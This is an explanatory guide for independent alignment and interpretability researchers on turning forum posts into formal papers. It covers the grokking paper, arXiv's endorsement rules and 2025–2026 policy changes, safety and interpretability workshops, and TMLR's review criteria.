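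- **Amount of data:** Networks grokked when they trained on 30 to 50 percent of the pairs. With 60 percent or more they learned the general rule straight away, and with 20 percent or less they had not learned it after 40,000 passes.
- **Other sums:** When the researchers replaced 113 with 53, the network needed stronger regularisation before it would grok. With 401, they could not get it to grok at all, because it learned the general rule immediately.
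- **Other constraints:** The original network used weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights. Networks without any regularisation did not grok. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could replace weight decay, but a third method did not work.

These results make the claim about the algorithm more convincing, because it no longer depends on one training run. They also show that grokking happens only under fairly narrow conditions, which a reader of the post could only have suspected.

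The paper has more thorough ablations too. The post mentioned in a footnote that replacing the network's neuron activity with a simple formula left the loss unchanged. In the paper, the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with formulas, which raised loss by 3 percent. When they kept only the parts of the formulas that the addition algorithm needs, loss fell by 77 percent. This is stronger evidence that they had found what the network was doing, not just a pattern that accompanied it.

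Peer review missed a contradiction in an appendix of the arXiv version. The appendix says that weaker weight decay makes grokking slower, but the average times it gives show the opposite. The post originally contained a similar mistake, saying that loss on unseen data stayed low when in fact it stayed high. A forum reader pointed it out in the comments.

Nobody recorded how many hours the second version took, but it needed more people. The paper had five authors, up from two on the post, and they thanked two other people for substantial editing. Jess Smith, another independent researcher, ran experiments with different settings. Chan analysed how far the results held for other networks and did much of the writing.

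In a later review on the forum, Nanda said that submitting to ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer. He gave most of the credit to Chan, who had also done almost all the work of meeting academic conventions, which Nanda found tedious. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the conference from that of a skilled co-author. Chan might have improved a second forum post just as much, but that post might not have been written without a conference to aim for.

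Researchers still use progress measures, the idea that the paper put first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, treats them as a tool in their own right and describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated them most completely. It also notes the limitation that researchers usually have to understand the finished network before they can define a measure and apply it to earlier stages of training. Nanda and his co-authors had acknowledged that their measures could not predict when a sudden improvement would come.

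### Have AI tools made conversion cheaper?

AI tools now help with most of these steps. In 2025 Nanda already recommended language models for quick literature reviews, but he thought reading the papers yourself was much better, though far slower. In January 2026 a GitHub user, max-andr (2026), combined published advice from Nanda, Steinhardt and two other researchers into *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide*, an instruction file for Anthropic's AI model, Claude. SkillsCat's *ML Paper Writing for Top AI Conferences*, an add-on for AI agents, covers drafting a paper from a folder of research code, finding related work and checking citations, and includes LaTeX templates.

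Neither tool comes with a measurement of the time it saves. The biggest savings are probably in formatting, including the LaTeX and TikZ work that Manheim considered a waste of effort. Repeating a small experiment with different settings, as the grokking paper did, should also take less time when an agent can write and run the code. AI tools may not save much time on choosing the claims or deciding whether an experiment supports them, since the author still has to check the answer. arXiv submissions doubled in two years, which suggests that papers have become easier to produce but doesn't show how much easier. Nobody seems to have repeated Rice's log with current tools, so the hours from 2022 are best read as an upper estimate for formatting and a rough guide to everything else.

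## What does arXiv accept, and how can an unaffiliated author get in?

arXiv started in 1991 as a way for physicists to exchange new papers by computer, and it now covers mathematics, computer science and several other fields. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says the early users were professional researchers with reputations to protect. They posted a paper when they thought it was ready, because their colleagues would notice if it was bad. An unaffiliated newcomer usually has no such reputation, so arXiv asks an established author to vouch for them.

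arXiv tightened its rules four times between October 2025 and October 2026. The changes affect forum authors very unevenly. Someone with a finished experiment mainly needs one willing endorser, while someone with a conceptual essay may have to get through peer review first.

### From account to announcement

An author registers an account, starts a submission and chooses a subject category. If they have never submitted in that subject area, arXiv normally requires an endorsement before they can continue. They can then submit the paper, which moderators review before it becomes public.

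arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in the subject. According to Sigurðsson, a paper by an established author usually passes unless something raises a concern, but new authors get a closer look. Most of the time, a moderator glances at the title and abstract, often recognises the authors, and lets the paper through. Moderators put a smaller share on hold because those papers may be in the wrong category, outside arXiv's scope, complete nonsense, or just odd enough to need checking.

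arXiv's moderators expect a submission to look like a scholarly paper, with proper sections and references and a fairly neutral tone. It should also contain original, substantial research that will interest others in the field. arXiv may decline course projects, research proposals and papers that need a lot of revision. These standards exclude many good forum posts, such as a list of experiments the author hopes someone will run.

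Moderators don't explain how to improve a rejected paper. Authors can appeal, but arXiv sometimes won't consider the appeal until a journal has accepted the paper, and its decision on the appeal is final. arXiv also scrutinizes an author's later submissions more closely after a rejection, so it is a bad idea to submit a rough version just to see whether it gets accepted, as Nanda did with a printed copy of his grokking post.

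If the paper passes, arXiv announces it in the category's mailing and keeps it permanently. Authors can upload corrected versions, but they can't delete a paper just because they've changed their minds. Manheim later thought one of his papers should not have gone on arXiv, and a forum post would have been easier for him to take down.

### What an endorser vouches for

Endorsers are arXiv authors with enough papers in the relevant subject area. The number required varies by area, and arXiv has tried to set it so that anyone active in a field for a few years will qualify. Only papers submitted between three months and five years ago count.

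The author sends the endorser a six-character code, which the endorser enters on a form along with a yes or a no. arXiv keeps the answer private. Ignoring the request counts as abstaining, but arXiv records a "no" as a negative vote, so it makes sense to ask whether someone is willing before sending them the code.

An endorser should either know the author or see the paper, and should check that the paper suits the subject area. They don't have to read it closely or decide whether it is correct, as a peer reviewer would. arXiv asks them to refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field, or if the work has no connection to current research. An endorsement also covers the author's later papers in the same area, which the endorser will probably never see. arXiv's moderators can still reject any of these papers, including the first.

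Authors who don't know an endorser can look for one on arXiv, where every abstract page has a link that shows which of the paper's authors qualify. *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's guide for mathematicians, recommends starting with the recent arXiv papers that the manuscript cites, and suggests that authors can send a scholarly profile or the manuscript itself with their request. arXiv considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of people at once or to keep asking the same person. Forum authors may do better asking a researcher who left a thoughtful comment on the original post than sending a cold email, because the commenter has already read the work.

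### Choosing a category

Most alignment papers belong in one of four computer science categories.

| Category | Subject | Alignment work that fits |
|---|---|---|
| cs.LG | Machine learning | Training experiments, robustness, most interpretability research |
| cs.CL | Computation and language | Experiments on how language models process or produce text |
| cs.AI | Artificial intelligence, apart from areas with their own category | Planning, reasoning under uncertainty, formal models of agents |
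| cs.CY | Computers and society | Governance, ethics, the effects of AI on people and institutions |

These categories overlap a lot. A study of deception in a language model could go in any of the first three. The author picks one main category and can ask to list the paper in others, so that it appears in their mailings too. Moderators can change either choice. The best main category is usually the one with most of the papers the author is building on, since those papers' authors are the most likely readers and endorsers.

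The rule on position papers applies to all of computer science, so an opinion piece submitted to cs.CY is still subject to it. cs.AI has become very crowded, with submissions growing more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026.

### Four rule changes in a year

arXiv announced the earliest of the four changes on 31 October 2025, in *Attention Authors* (2025). Its computer science section now considers review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a point of view, only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted them. Acceptance at a workshop generally isn't enough, because arXiv doesn't think workshop reviewing is rigorous enough. Authors have to send proof of acceptance, and The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that arXiv would probably reject papers without it.

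arXiv's reason was that language models had made these papers very easy to produce. Many of the reviews it received were little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv also said that it had never officially accepted either type of paper, and that moderators had let them in at their own discretion when they were rare and mostly good. Ordinary research papers are exempt, including research on the social effects of technology.

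arXiv next changed its endorsement rules on 21 January 2026. Until then, a first-time submitter needed only an email address from a reputable institution, according to the science journalist Jones (2026). Newcomers now need an endorsement from an established author in their field, though people who have already posted in the same section do not. In mathematics, arXiv still endorses some authors automatically, but they must have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. Guides written before January 2026 that tell authors to sign up with a university address and skip endorsement are out of date.

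Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, linked this rule to a growing number of fraudulent submissions, many of them AI-generated. He said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish (Library Learning Space, 2026). Asking for an institutional address does little to stop them, since any first-year student has one.

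In May 2026 arXiv said it would ban authors for a year if they submitted unchecked AI output. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026) in July that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real results. According to Particle News, a moderator has to document the problem and a more senior volunteer has to confirm it. The author can appeal. After the year, the author can ask for reinstatement, but in some cases arXiv will then accept only peer-reviewed work, typically until the author has submitted three such papers.

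Under the ban, arXiv still lets authors use AI tools if they disclose any significant use and take responsibility for the result. Sigurðsson said the ban enforces rules arXiv already had. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed it, but some doubted that arXiv could enforce it on so many papers. arXiv may miss invented data in a fluent paper, though made-up references are easy to prove.

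The latest change is the limit of two submissions a month, which took effect on 1 October 2026. 闻 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, went through the details:

- The limit covers all of arXiv, so an author can't submit two papers to cs.AI and two more to cs.LG.
- Rejected papers count, because moderators have already spent time on them.
- Papers that the author deletes before arXiv announces them don't count.
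- Only the person who submits a paper uses up their allowance. The co-authors keep theirs.
- arXiv makes no exceptions for conference deadlines.

Since 2024, arXiv has also limited each person to three active submissions at a time. Authors can correct mistakes without using up their two monthly submissions because new versions have a separate limit of one a week, which applies only after the fifth version.

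### Why arXiv imposed the limit

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, so it took eight years for the monthly total to double. It nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Those papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five submissions.

Boboris said there used to be a practical limit to how many papers one person could write, and moderators could deal individually with the few who far exceeded it. Nobody is sure where that limit is now. arXiv calls the new rule a stopgap while it works out a reasonable rate and improves its moderation tools.

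Not all of the extra papers are fraudulent. A real experiment can easily lead to the kinds of papers arXiv complains about. Gault (2026), writing for the technology news site 404 Media, listed these as "thin" papers on very narrow questions, "salami" papers that slice one study into several, and papers with dense AI-written text.

The limit of two submissions per person has not reduced the total so far. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4 percent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to judge by, and the total might have been higher without the limit. But the limit can only affect people who would have submitted three or more papers, so the growth will continue if most of it comes from more people submitting one or two each.

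### What the rules mean for three authors

Endorsement is the main obstacle for a newcomer who has tested an interpretability method and written up the results, but has no university address or co-authors. The rule on reviews and position papers doesn't apply, and the monthly limit usually doesn't either. The January change didn't directly affect this author, who never had an institutional address, but it put many students in the same position, so endorsers are probably getting more requests from strangers.

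The monthly limit matters only if something goes wrong. An author with two rejections in October would have to wait until November to try again. An author who notices a problem after submitting should delete the paper before a moderator rejects it, because deleting it restores the allowance. They should also check by hand that every reference exists, since a year's ban would hurt an unaffiliated author more than a university researcher, who would still have a job and a publication record at the end of it.

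**A newcomer with a conceptual essay** has the same trouble finding an endorser, but moderation is a bigger problem. If the essay argues that, say, a popular approach to alignment can't work, moderators may well consider it a position paper. It would then need acceptance from a journal or conference before it could go on arXiv, which defeats most of the purpose of a preprint. Brauner's advice to put the best forum posts on arXiv was reasonable for such essays in 2022 but often won't work now.

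The author may be able to turn the essay from opinion into research by defining a problem formally and proving something about it, or by working through a model with a result that wasn't obvious. Moderators decide whether the paper counts as research, and they may read little more than the abstract, so the abstract should lead with the result. Calling an unchanged essay a research paper is unlikely to help, and if it fails, the rejection will count against the author later.

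The rule covers only the computer science section, but that section isn't easy to avoid. arXiv has no general philosophy section, and moderators can move a paper submitted to the wrong section. A mathematical paper on decision theory might belong in another section, but an essay about language models probably doesn't.

The January rule is barely an obstacle for **a fellowship scholar with a published mentor**. The mentor knows the scholar and the subject, which is what arXiv wants from an endorser. A mentor who is also a co-author can submit the paper directly.

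It is still better for the scholar to get an endorsement and submit the paper. A mentor with four scholars who all finish in the same month can submit only two of their papers, and arXiv won't make an exception for a conference deadline. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around the limit by having different people submit, and mentors can do the same. The scholar will also need the endorsement for any later paper written without the mentor. One co-authored paper on arXiv may not be enough for an automatic endorsement if the scholar has no institutional address.

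The ban gives mentors a reason to read the bibliography. arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible for a paper, so a reference that a scholar copied from a chatbot could bar the mentor from submitting for a year too. Some mentors may become more reluctant to put their names on papers they have not checked closely.

### OSF and other preprint servers

arXiv isn't the only place to put a preprint. Byrnes wrote a long series of forum posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), about how to make an AI safe if its designers build it on the same principles as the human brain. It is also available as a 225-page PDF on OSF, a site where researchers in any field can share papers and data. Sciety, a site that tracks preprints, has a record of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* with a version number and a DOI, a permanent identifier that other authors can cite.

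The series would be hard to classify under arXiv's present rules. Byrnes uses six chapters on neuroscience to argue for a particular picture of how the brain learns, and the stated aim is to take readers with no background up to the unsolved problems. The series therefore has features of a textbook, a review and a position paper, though it also contains original ideas. If moderators treated it as a review or position paper, Byrnes would need a journal or conference to accept it first, and very few would consider a 225-page manuscript.

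OSF gives such work a stable, citable page, but few machine learning researchers are likely to browse the site, so an author will have to send people the link, much as they would with a forum post.

Other servers are under pressure too. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), said the pause was meant to relieve moderators, give them time to write a policy and encourage people writing about AI to go elsewhere. SocArXiv still accepted some empirical research on AI in society but rejected theories about the future of AI, a category that would have included much alignment writing.

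University researchers can also fall back on their library's repository. In response to arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers, the Stanford Digital Repository reminded Stanford authors that they could get a DOI from their library. An independent researcher can get one from an open repository such as Zenodo, but without a university's name attached.

### Is arXiv keeping out the wrong people?

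An obvious complaint about endorsement is that it depends on contacts, so a capable researcher who knows nobody may fail while a weak one with a friendly colleague gets through. *Open Letter* (2026), which an independent researcher published on Zenodo, makes a related complaint. In January 2026, the researcher told arXiv that the system put disabled people at a disadvantage and asked for an accommodation, proposing a provisional route in which arXiv would review such papers itself. arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and that it kept no list of potential endorsers beyond what was on its site.

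The letter gives only the researcher's side of the dispute, including the claim that arXiv broke US disability law. The exchange ended five days before the January rule took effect, so it concerns the older, milder system. The proposal would help people without contacts, but it would add work for staff and moderators who already can't keep up.

arXiv's defence of endorsement is that it costs far less than peer review, which helps keep the service free. It admits that the system may be imperfect, and points out that people who can't get an endorsement can still post their work on their own website or send it to a journal. This is a fairly good answer for forum authors, whose work is already public. They lose the search results and citations that come with arXiv, but nobody has silenced them.

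The monthly limit has drawn a different objection. The biologist Avasthi (2026) argued that arXiv now lets its volunteers' time determine how much science enters the record, when AI tools let researchers get from a question to a result in days. Hahnel (2026), who works at the research repository Figshare, made a similar point in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* He has seen the same surge at Figshare but doesn't think more publishing is bad just because a server can't cope with it. He would rather show readers what checks each piece of work has had, and have authors use AI to check their work before asking other people to.

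Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, defended the limit in a statement that Gault quoted. He said a fairly small proportion of authors submit many poor papers and take up far more than their share of moderators' time, which can delay everyone else's papers by days or weeks. For independent researchers, his argument seems more persuasive than Avasthi's objection. Very few of them finish more than two papers a month, and as new authors they are among the most likely to be queued for a closer look, so they gain more than they lose if the limit shortens that queue.

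The rule on position papers is harder on unaffiliated authors. It excludes careful arguments along with AI-written filler, because telling them apart takes more expert time than arXiv has. University researchers face the same rule, but they are more likely to have colleagues who know which venues take such papers and how to write for them.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many newcomers give up because they can't find an endorser, or how many conceptual papers arXiv has turned away since October 2025. Without those figures, we can't tell how much good work the rules keep out.

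## What do safety and interpretability workshops offer a newcomer?

A workshop is often the quickest way for a newcomer to find out how good a paper is, which arXiv's moderators don't judge. Many organisers take papers as short as four pages and reply in about a month, and the author can usually still publish the work elsewhere. Organisers also tend to accept a large share of submissions, so acceptance is fairly weak evidence of quality.

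### How a workshop comes together

A workshop begins as a proposal from a small group of researchers. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, allowed each group three pages on the topic and programme, and two on the organisers and reviewers.

Most workshop proposals are rejected. ICML received 247 for 2026, up from about 150 the year before, and had room for 44. Neu and Paquette (2026) write in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they first cut the list to about 70 by removing any proposal with a shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers. They then compared proposals on similar topics, and they admit that the final choices partly reflected their own taste. ICLR (2026) accepted 40 of 135 proposals and NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454, so rates across the three conferences ranged from 18 to 30 percent. NeurIPS accepted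 24.52 percent of main-track papers in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so by this crude measure, getting a workshop accepted is about as hard as getting a paper into the main conference.

The successful groups publish a call for papers, and authors upload their manuscripts to OpenReview. The organisers then have to find volunteer reviewers. Zamzmi and colleagues want every paper to get three reviews and no reviewer to take on more than three papers, so a workshop needs at least as many reviewers as submissions. Organisers therefore recruit widely. In August 2025 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked for help from anyone who had written a paper on the subject, so an author's reviewer might be a leading expert or someone who published their first paper a year earlier.

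Review is usually double-blind, so a forum author has to take their name off the manuscript and should avoid identifying the original post as their own. Some workshops also don't let authors respond to reviews before the decision. At the Actionable Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2025, for example, authors had no chance to correct a reviewer who had misread their paper.

Most accepted authors present a poster, and a few give talks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2024 had two one-hour poster sessions, an hour of talks by authors and an hour of shorter "spotlight" talks. Invited speakers and a panel took up much of the rest of the day.

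### Why the format suits a forum post

The 2024 workshop took short papers of up to four pages and long ones of up to eight. References and appendices could be any length, but reviewers didn't have to read them. Four pages is about right for a forum post with one claim and one good experiment, and the limit forces the author to narrow the work as Nanda recommends. The *Call for Papers* for CogInterp, another interpretability workshop, required all the main results, figures and tables to fit within a strict four-page limit. ICLR required its 2026 workshops to support a track for "tiny papers".

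Short papers also take less work to write. Rice logged 89 hours on a full-length manuscript, and a four-page paper on a finished experiment should take far fewer, though nobody seems to have measured this.

Reviewers at the 2024 workshop judged originality, technical strength and relevance. The organisers also welcomed work that forum authors often produce and conferences rarely want, including careful negative results, software, coding tutorials, position pieces and "distillations", which explain important ideas that earlier authors explained badly. The 2025 organisers reduced the test to whether authors "convincingly argue for why they further the field" (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025).

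arXiv doesn't usually count a workshop's review, so the author of a conceptual essay might present it at a workshop and still be unable to post it as a preprint. They may get a public copy on OpenReview instead. CogInterp's organisers, for example, post accepted papers there as non-archival reports.

An earlier forum post is unlikely to disqualify a workshop submission. The 2024 organisers excluded only work that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already published or accepted. They allowed papers under review elsewhere and papers from other non-archival workshops.

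All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, so an author can later add experiments and submit a longer version to a main conference. Reviewers there won't give it credit for the workshop acceptance.

Workshops attached to other conferences can have different rules. According to the *Call for Papers* for BlackboxNLP, which NLP researchers have run since 2018, full papers go into published proceedings and cannot appear anywhere else. Researchers who want to publish their work elsewhere later can submit a two-page non-archival abstract instead. In 2026 BlackboxNLP had a special track for papers that reproduce established interpretability results, which is useful for anyone who has written the kind of replication that Nanda thinks reviewers undervalue.

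### From one safety workshop to many

The NeurIPS 2022 ML Safety Workshop covered robustness, monitoring, alignment and the wider risks of how people deploy machine learning. Its organisers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, the workshop offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that explained how the research related to catastrophic or existential risks from AI.

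The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop followed at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. It offered only $1,750 in cash prizes but attracted over 140 submissions, and the organisers accepted 93. Nanda and Chan, who had worked together on the grokking paper, were on the organising committee. The committee said that researchers in industry and academia were working in separate circles with different terms and notation, and it wanted to bring them together. Saphra, who would soon criticise the field for ignoring earlier work, was on the panel. Meeting both groups is more useful than another round of LessWrong comments for a forum author who may be repeating older research without knowing it.

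The second mechanistic interpretability workshop took place at NeurIPS on 7 December 2025. Long papers could be up to nine pages. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno write in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their summary of the third workshop, that the second attracted over 600 people. They planned the third, at ICML 2026 in Seoul, around a dispute between "ambitious" researchers, who want a deep understanding of how models work, and "pragmatic" ones, who put more weight on usefulness.

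Newcomers can't assume that a workshop will return. Organisers have to apply again each time, and ICML told applicants for 2026 that a proposal for the first or second workshop on a theme is more likely to succeed than one for a long-running workshop. It also gave "AI Safety" as an example of a topic too broad to stand out. This may help explain why safety research is now spread over many narrower workshops. ICML 2026 had workshops on technical AI governance, pluralistic alignment (aligning AI with people whose values differ) and the safety of AI agents. Another, Philosophy Meets Machine Learning, suits conceptual work better than most.

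None of the 102 workshops at NeurIPS 2026 has "Mechanistic Interpretability" or "ML Safety" as its title. The closest matches include:

- **Sydney:** Interpretability as a Science, Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems, and the third workshop on Agents in the Wild, which covers safety and security.
- **Paris:** Foundations of Language Model Security.
- **Atlanta:** Interpretability for Discovery, and Can We Trust the Judge?, which is about using models to evaluate other models.

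*Interpretability as a Science* (Sridhar, Goyal and colleagues) has about 50 contributed papers in its programme. It takes place on 11 December, the same day as the *NeurIPS 2026 Workshop on Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems* (Shen, Thakkar and colleagues), so anyone interested in both will have to choose one or move between rooms.

### How the deadlines fit together

In 2026 an author working on interpretability could have used these dates:

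| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 May | Deadline for main-conference papers at NeurIPS |
| 8 May | Deadline for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML |
| 12 June | The workshop's organisers send their decisions |
| 10 and 11 July | ICML workshops in Seoul |
| 29 August | Suggested deadline for NeurIPS workshop papers |
| 29 September | Last day for NeurIPS workshop organisers to send decisions |
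| 11 to 13 December | NeurIPS workshops in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta |

The deadline for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026 was two days after the NeurIPS deadline listed in the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker. The workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) explicitly welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS, so an author could submit a full paper to NeurIPS and send the same work to the workshop that week.

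The workshop's decision would come in June and the conversations in Seoul would happen in July, while NeurIPS reviewers still had the full paper. Any feedback would come too late to change the version they were reading, but if NeurIPS rejected the paper in the autumn, the author would already have a second set of comments to use in the next version.

Someone who published a forum post in June would do better to aim for the August deadline. They would get a decision by the end of September and present in December. If the next NeurIPS main-conference deadline is again in early May, they would have about seven months from that decision, and nearly five from the workshop, to extend the work.

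A workshop's own page is the most reliable source for its dates, which can differ from the conference's. ICML suggested that its 2026 workshops collect papers by 24 April and gave 15 May as the last day for decisions, but the interpretability workshop announced later dates for both. In 2024 the interpretability workshop's organisers told people without an institutional email address to open their OpenReview accounts 15 days before the deadline.

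In 2024 the organisers refused papers already accepted at a peer-reviewed conference, but in 2026 they welcomed papers from ICML's main conference. NeurIPS discourages this, and Zamzmi and colleagues want organisers to keep out finished, published work. At a workshop that allows it, a newcomer with a four-page paper may present alongside someone with a main-conference paper.

### Reviews, contacts and the price of a ticket

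An author whose paper is accepted usually gets a few reviews, but the reviewers are volunteers reading a short paper on a tight schedule. Many authors get more useful feedback from presenting a poster for an hour. Researchers who know the subject ask questions, and the author learns from them which parts are unclear.

Organisers make some effort to help people meet. Before the 2025 event, Nanda used the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Sign up for the mech interp workshop directory!* (2025) to set up a public list of attendees who were happy for others to contact them. He urged people to arrange meetings earlier in the week, since the workshop was on the last day. In *Reflection*, jeybird248, an undergraduate who attended NeurIPS that year, found the main conference disappointing but the workshop conversations slower and more open. The student followed up with several people afterwards.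 This is one person's experience, but it fits the design of the workshops, where a few hundred people interested in the same narrow topic have more to discuss than the tens of thousands at the main conference.

A newcomer doesn't always need a paper to benefit from a workshop. The workshop's 2024 organisers welcomed people with no paper or research experience, as long as they had registered for ICML's workshop days. A poster still helps, because it gives strangers a reason to start a conversation.

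The main obstacle is the cost of attending. ICML gives each workshop five free registrations, which organisers usually pass on to invited speakers, and it doesn't cover even those speakers' travel. It wants workshops to put their content online for people who can't come, but a recording doesn't replace the conversations. Holding NeurIPS in three cities shortens only some journeys. None of the Paris workshops has interpretability in its title, so a European author with a paper at Interpretability as a Science has to get to Sydney. A university might pay for this, but an independent researcher needs several thousand dollars or a grant that covers travel.

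### Why organisers accept so many papers

The 2024 interpretability workshop accepted at most about two-thirds of its submissions, compared with about a quarter at the 2025 NeurIPS main track. The workshop therefore filtered out a much smaller share of papers, though the rates don't measure exactly how much easier it is to get in, because different people submit to each. NeurIPS requires organisers of returning workshops to report how many papers they received and accepted, but its guidance doesn't ask them to publish the figures, so outsiders often can't tell how selective a workshop was.

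People who want a dedicated alignment journal have complained that workshops filter submissions poorly, are expensive to attend, and don't provide the formal publications that careers depend on, but they agree that some good alignment research appears there.

Organisers can reasonably answer the complaint about filtering by pointing to the purpose of workshops. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025* (Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou) describes them as informal places to discuss work in progress and future directions. A strict reviewer would reject most unfinished work, including the projects that would improve most from discussion. In 2024, the interpretability workshop organisers credited some of the field's rapid growth to beginner-friendly tutorials and software, and asked how to keep the field open to newcomers. In 2025, they said they took "an expansive view" of what could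 help the field.

Accepting a weak paper by mistake does little harm at the workshop itself, because the paper takes up one poster board and attendees can judge it for themselves. The harm comes when someone who wasn't there takes the acceptance as proof of quality.

### When is a "NeurIPS paper" a workshop paper?

That confusion benefits companies that charge students for help with research. Algoverse (2025), a mentoring company, announced in October that 60 papers by 230 of its students had been accepted "to NeurIPS 2025", up from seven the year before. In his introduction, its founder, Kevin Zhu, called NeurIPS the most prestigious conference in AI and machine learning and didn't mention workshops.

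Every paper on Algoverse's list seems to be a workshop paper. Zhu grouped them under workshop names such as Mechanistic Interpretability and LLM Evaluation, with no heading for the main conference. The list has 63 entries but only 54 different titles, because nine entries repeat a paper listed under another workshop. Non-archival rules often allow two workshops to accept the same paper, so an author can list two acceptances on a CV for one piece of work. Eight of the papers were at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, and two of those earned spotlights.

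By December, Zhu's claimed total had grown to 113 papers for the year, with 89 at NeurIPS that week, according to the Guardian's article in GHLL's *Artificial intelligence research has a slop problem, academics say* (2025). Many of his co-authors were high school students. According to Futurism, each student pays $3,325 for a 12-week online course and is expected to submit work to conferences. Hany Farid, a professor at UC Berkeley, said he couldn't even carefully read 100 technical papers in a year.

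According to Briefly's *Artificial intelligence research has a slop problem, academics say*, Zhu told the Guardian that he helps review the methods and experimental design in proposals and comments on full drafts before submission. Zhu replied to critics on a forum by comparing the fee to tuition for a master's degree, and said it pays for mentoring, advice and computing power. He argued that many students, especially in high school, have no realistic way into a university lab. The company also runs an AI safety fellowship that is free to participants and funded by philanthropic organisations.

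The argument about access is a good one, and independent researchers have the same problem. But it doesn't justify leaving out the word "workshop", because doing so makes a real but modest achievement look like a much rarer one. MATS, by contrast, included the word when it wrote that research from its summer 2024 programme "was accepted to NeurIPS workshops", and it still listed that research among the group's notable results.

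Confusion between workshop papers and main conference papers hurts honest newcomers. An admissions officer who has seen a dozen teenagers with "NeurIPS papers" will probably start to discount the phrase, and someone with one careful workshop paper and no university affiliation has little else to show. The best they can do is name the workshop in full on their CV and link to the paper. A specialist can then read the four pages and judge the work, but other readers learn only that a few volunteer reviewers thought it was worth discussing.

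## What do TMLR and the main conferences ask for, and what do they leave out?

An author who wants a stronger credential than a workshop acceptance can submit to TMLR at almost any time of year, or wait for the next deadline at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Both routes suit a forum post that reports a clear experiment, but not a long argument about how future AI systems will reason. Some alignment researchers have started building venues for that kind of work.

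### TMLR's two questions

TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* give reviewers two questions to answer. The more important one is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims. If it doesn't, the authors can run more experiments or claim less. Claiming less helps independent researchers who can't afford more computing power. Someone who tested a method on one small model can drop the claim that it works on language models in general, and the narrower paper may be good enough to accept.

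The second question is whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings, and whether the paper explains them clearly. A reviewer who isn't sure whether anyone would be interested should assume that someone would. TMLR deliberately avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel". Reviewers aren't allowed to reject a paper because its method isn't new, or because it doesn't beat the best score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models.

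A correct paper can still fail the second question. TMLR's example is a class report that reruns the experiments from a published paper. Other researchers probably won't learn anything from it, even though the students did. A replication that systematically tests how far the original result holds, and draws lessons from it, could pass. A forum author with a replication should therefore test the result in new settings before submitting.

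TMLR judges a paper's significance after accepting it, by awarding certifications. The Featured Certification goes to papers that would probably have earned a talk at a top conference. Others recognise surveys and reproductions of earlier work, and the J2C Certification marks papers that suit the shared track at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. TMLR awarded 22 Reproducibility Certifications in 2024, up from 8 the year before, and 28 Survey Certifications, up from 14. A newcomer can formally publish modest, careful work in TMLR, but readers who want a sign that the work is important will look for a certification.

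### How a TMLR review proceeds

At TMLR, an action editor manages each review. The editor can reject a paper immediately if it is poor or out of scope, or if the journal has too few reviewers with the right expertise. Otherwise, the editor recruits at least three reviewers, and the anonymous manuscript becomes public on OpenReview. Other researchers can comment on it there or volunteer to review it.

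The reviewers can't see each other's reviews until all three are in. They answer yes or no to each of TMLR's two questions and explain why, but they don't recommend a decision yet, because TMLR wants them to keep an open mind while they talk to the authors. That discussion lasts two to four weeks, and the authors can upload as many revisions as they need. The reviewers then make their recommendations, and the editor accepts the paper, accepts it with minor revisions, or rejects it.

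If TMLR rejects a paper after review, the paper and its reviews stay online. The authors can reveal their names, but they then lose the right to submit a revised version to the journal. Before submitting, a forum author can read the public reviews of similar papers and compare the versions to see what their authors changed.

In November 2025, TMLR announced an optional HTML format that supports interactive figures and videos, which some forum authors already use in their posts.

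TMLR's biggest problem is the number of submissions. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica (2026) noted in June that the journal had gone from receiving 500 submissions about every 60 days to 500 every 19 days. At that rate it would get about 9,600 papers a year. If each paper went to three reviewers, and each reviewer took the default maximum of six papers a year, TMLR would need about 4,800 reviewers, up from about 1,500 at the old rate. Editors reject some papers without review, so the real numbers are lower, but the increase is still more than threefold.

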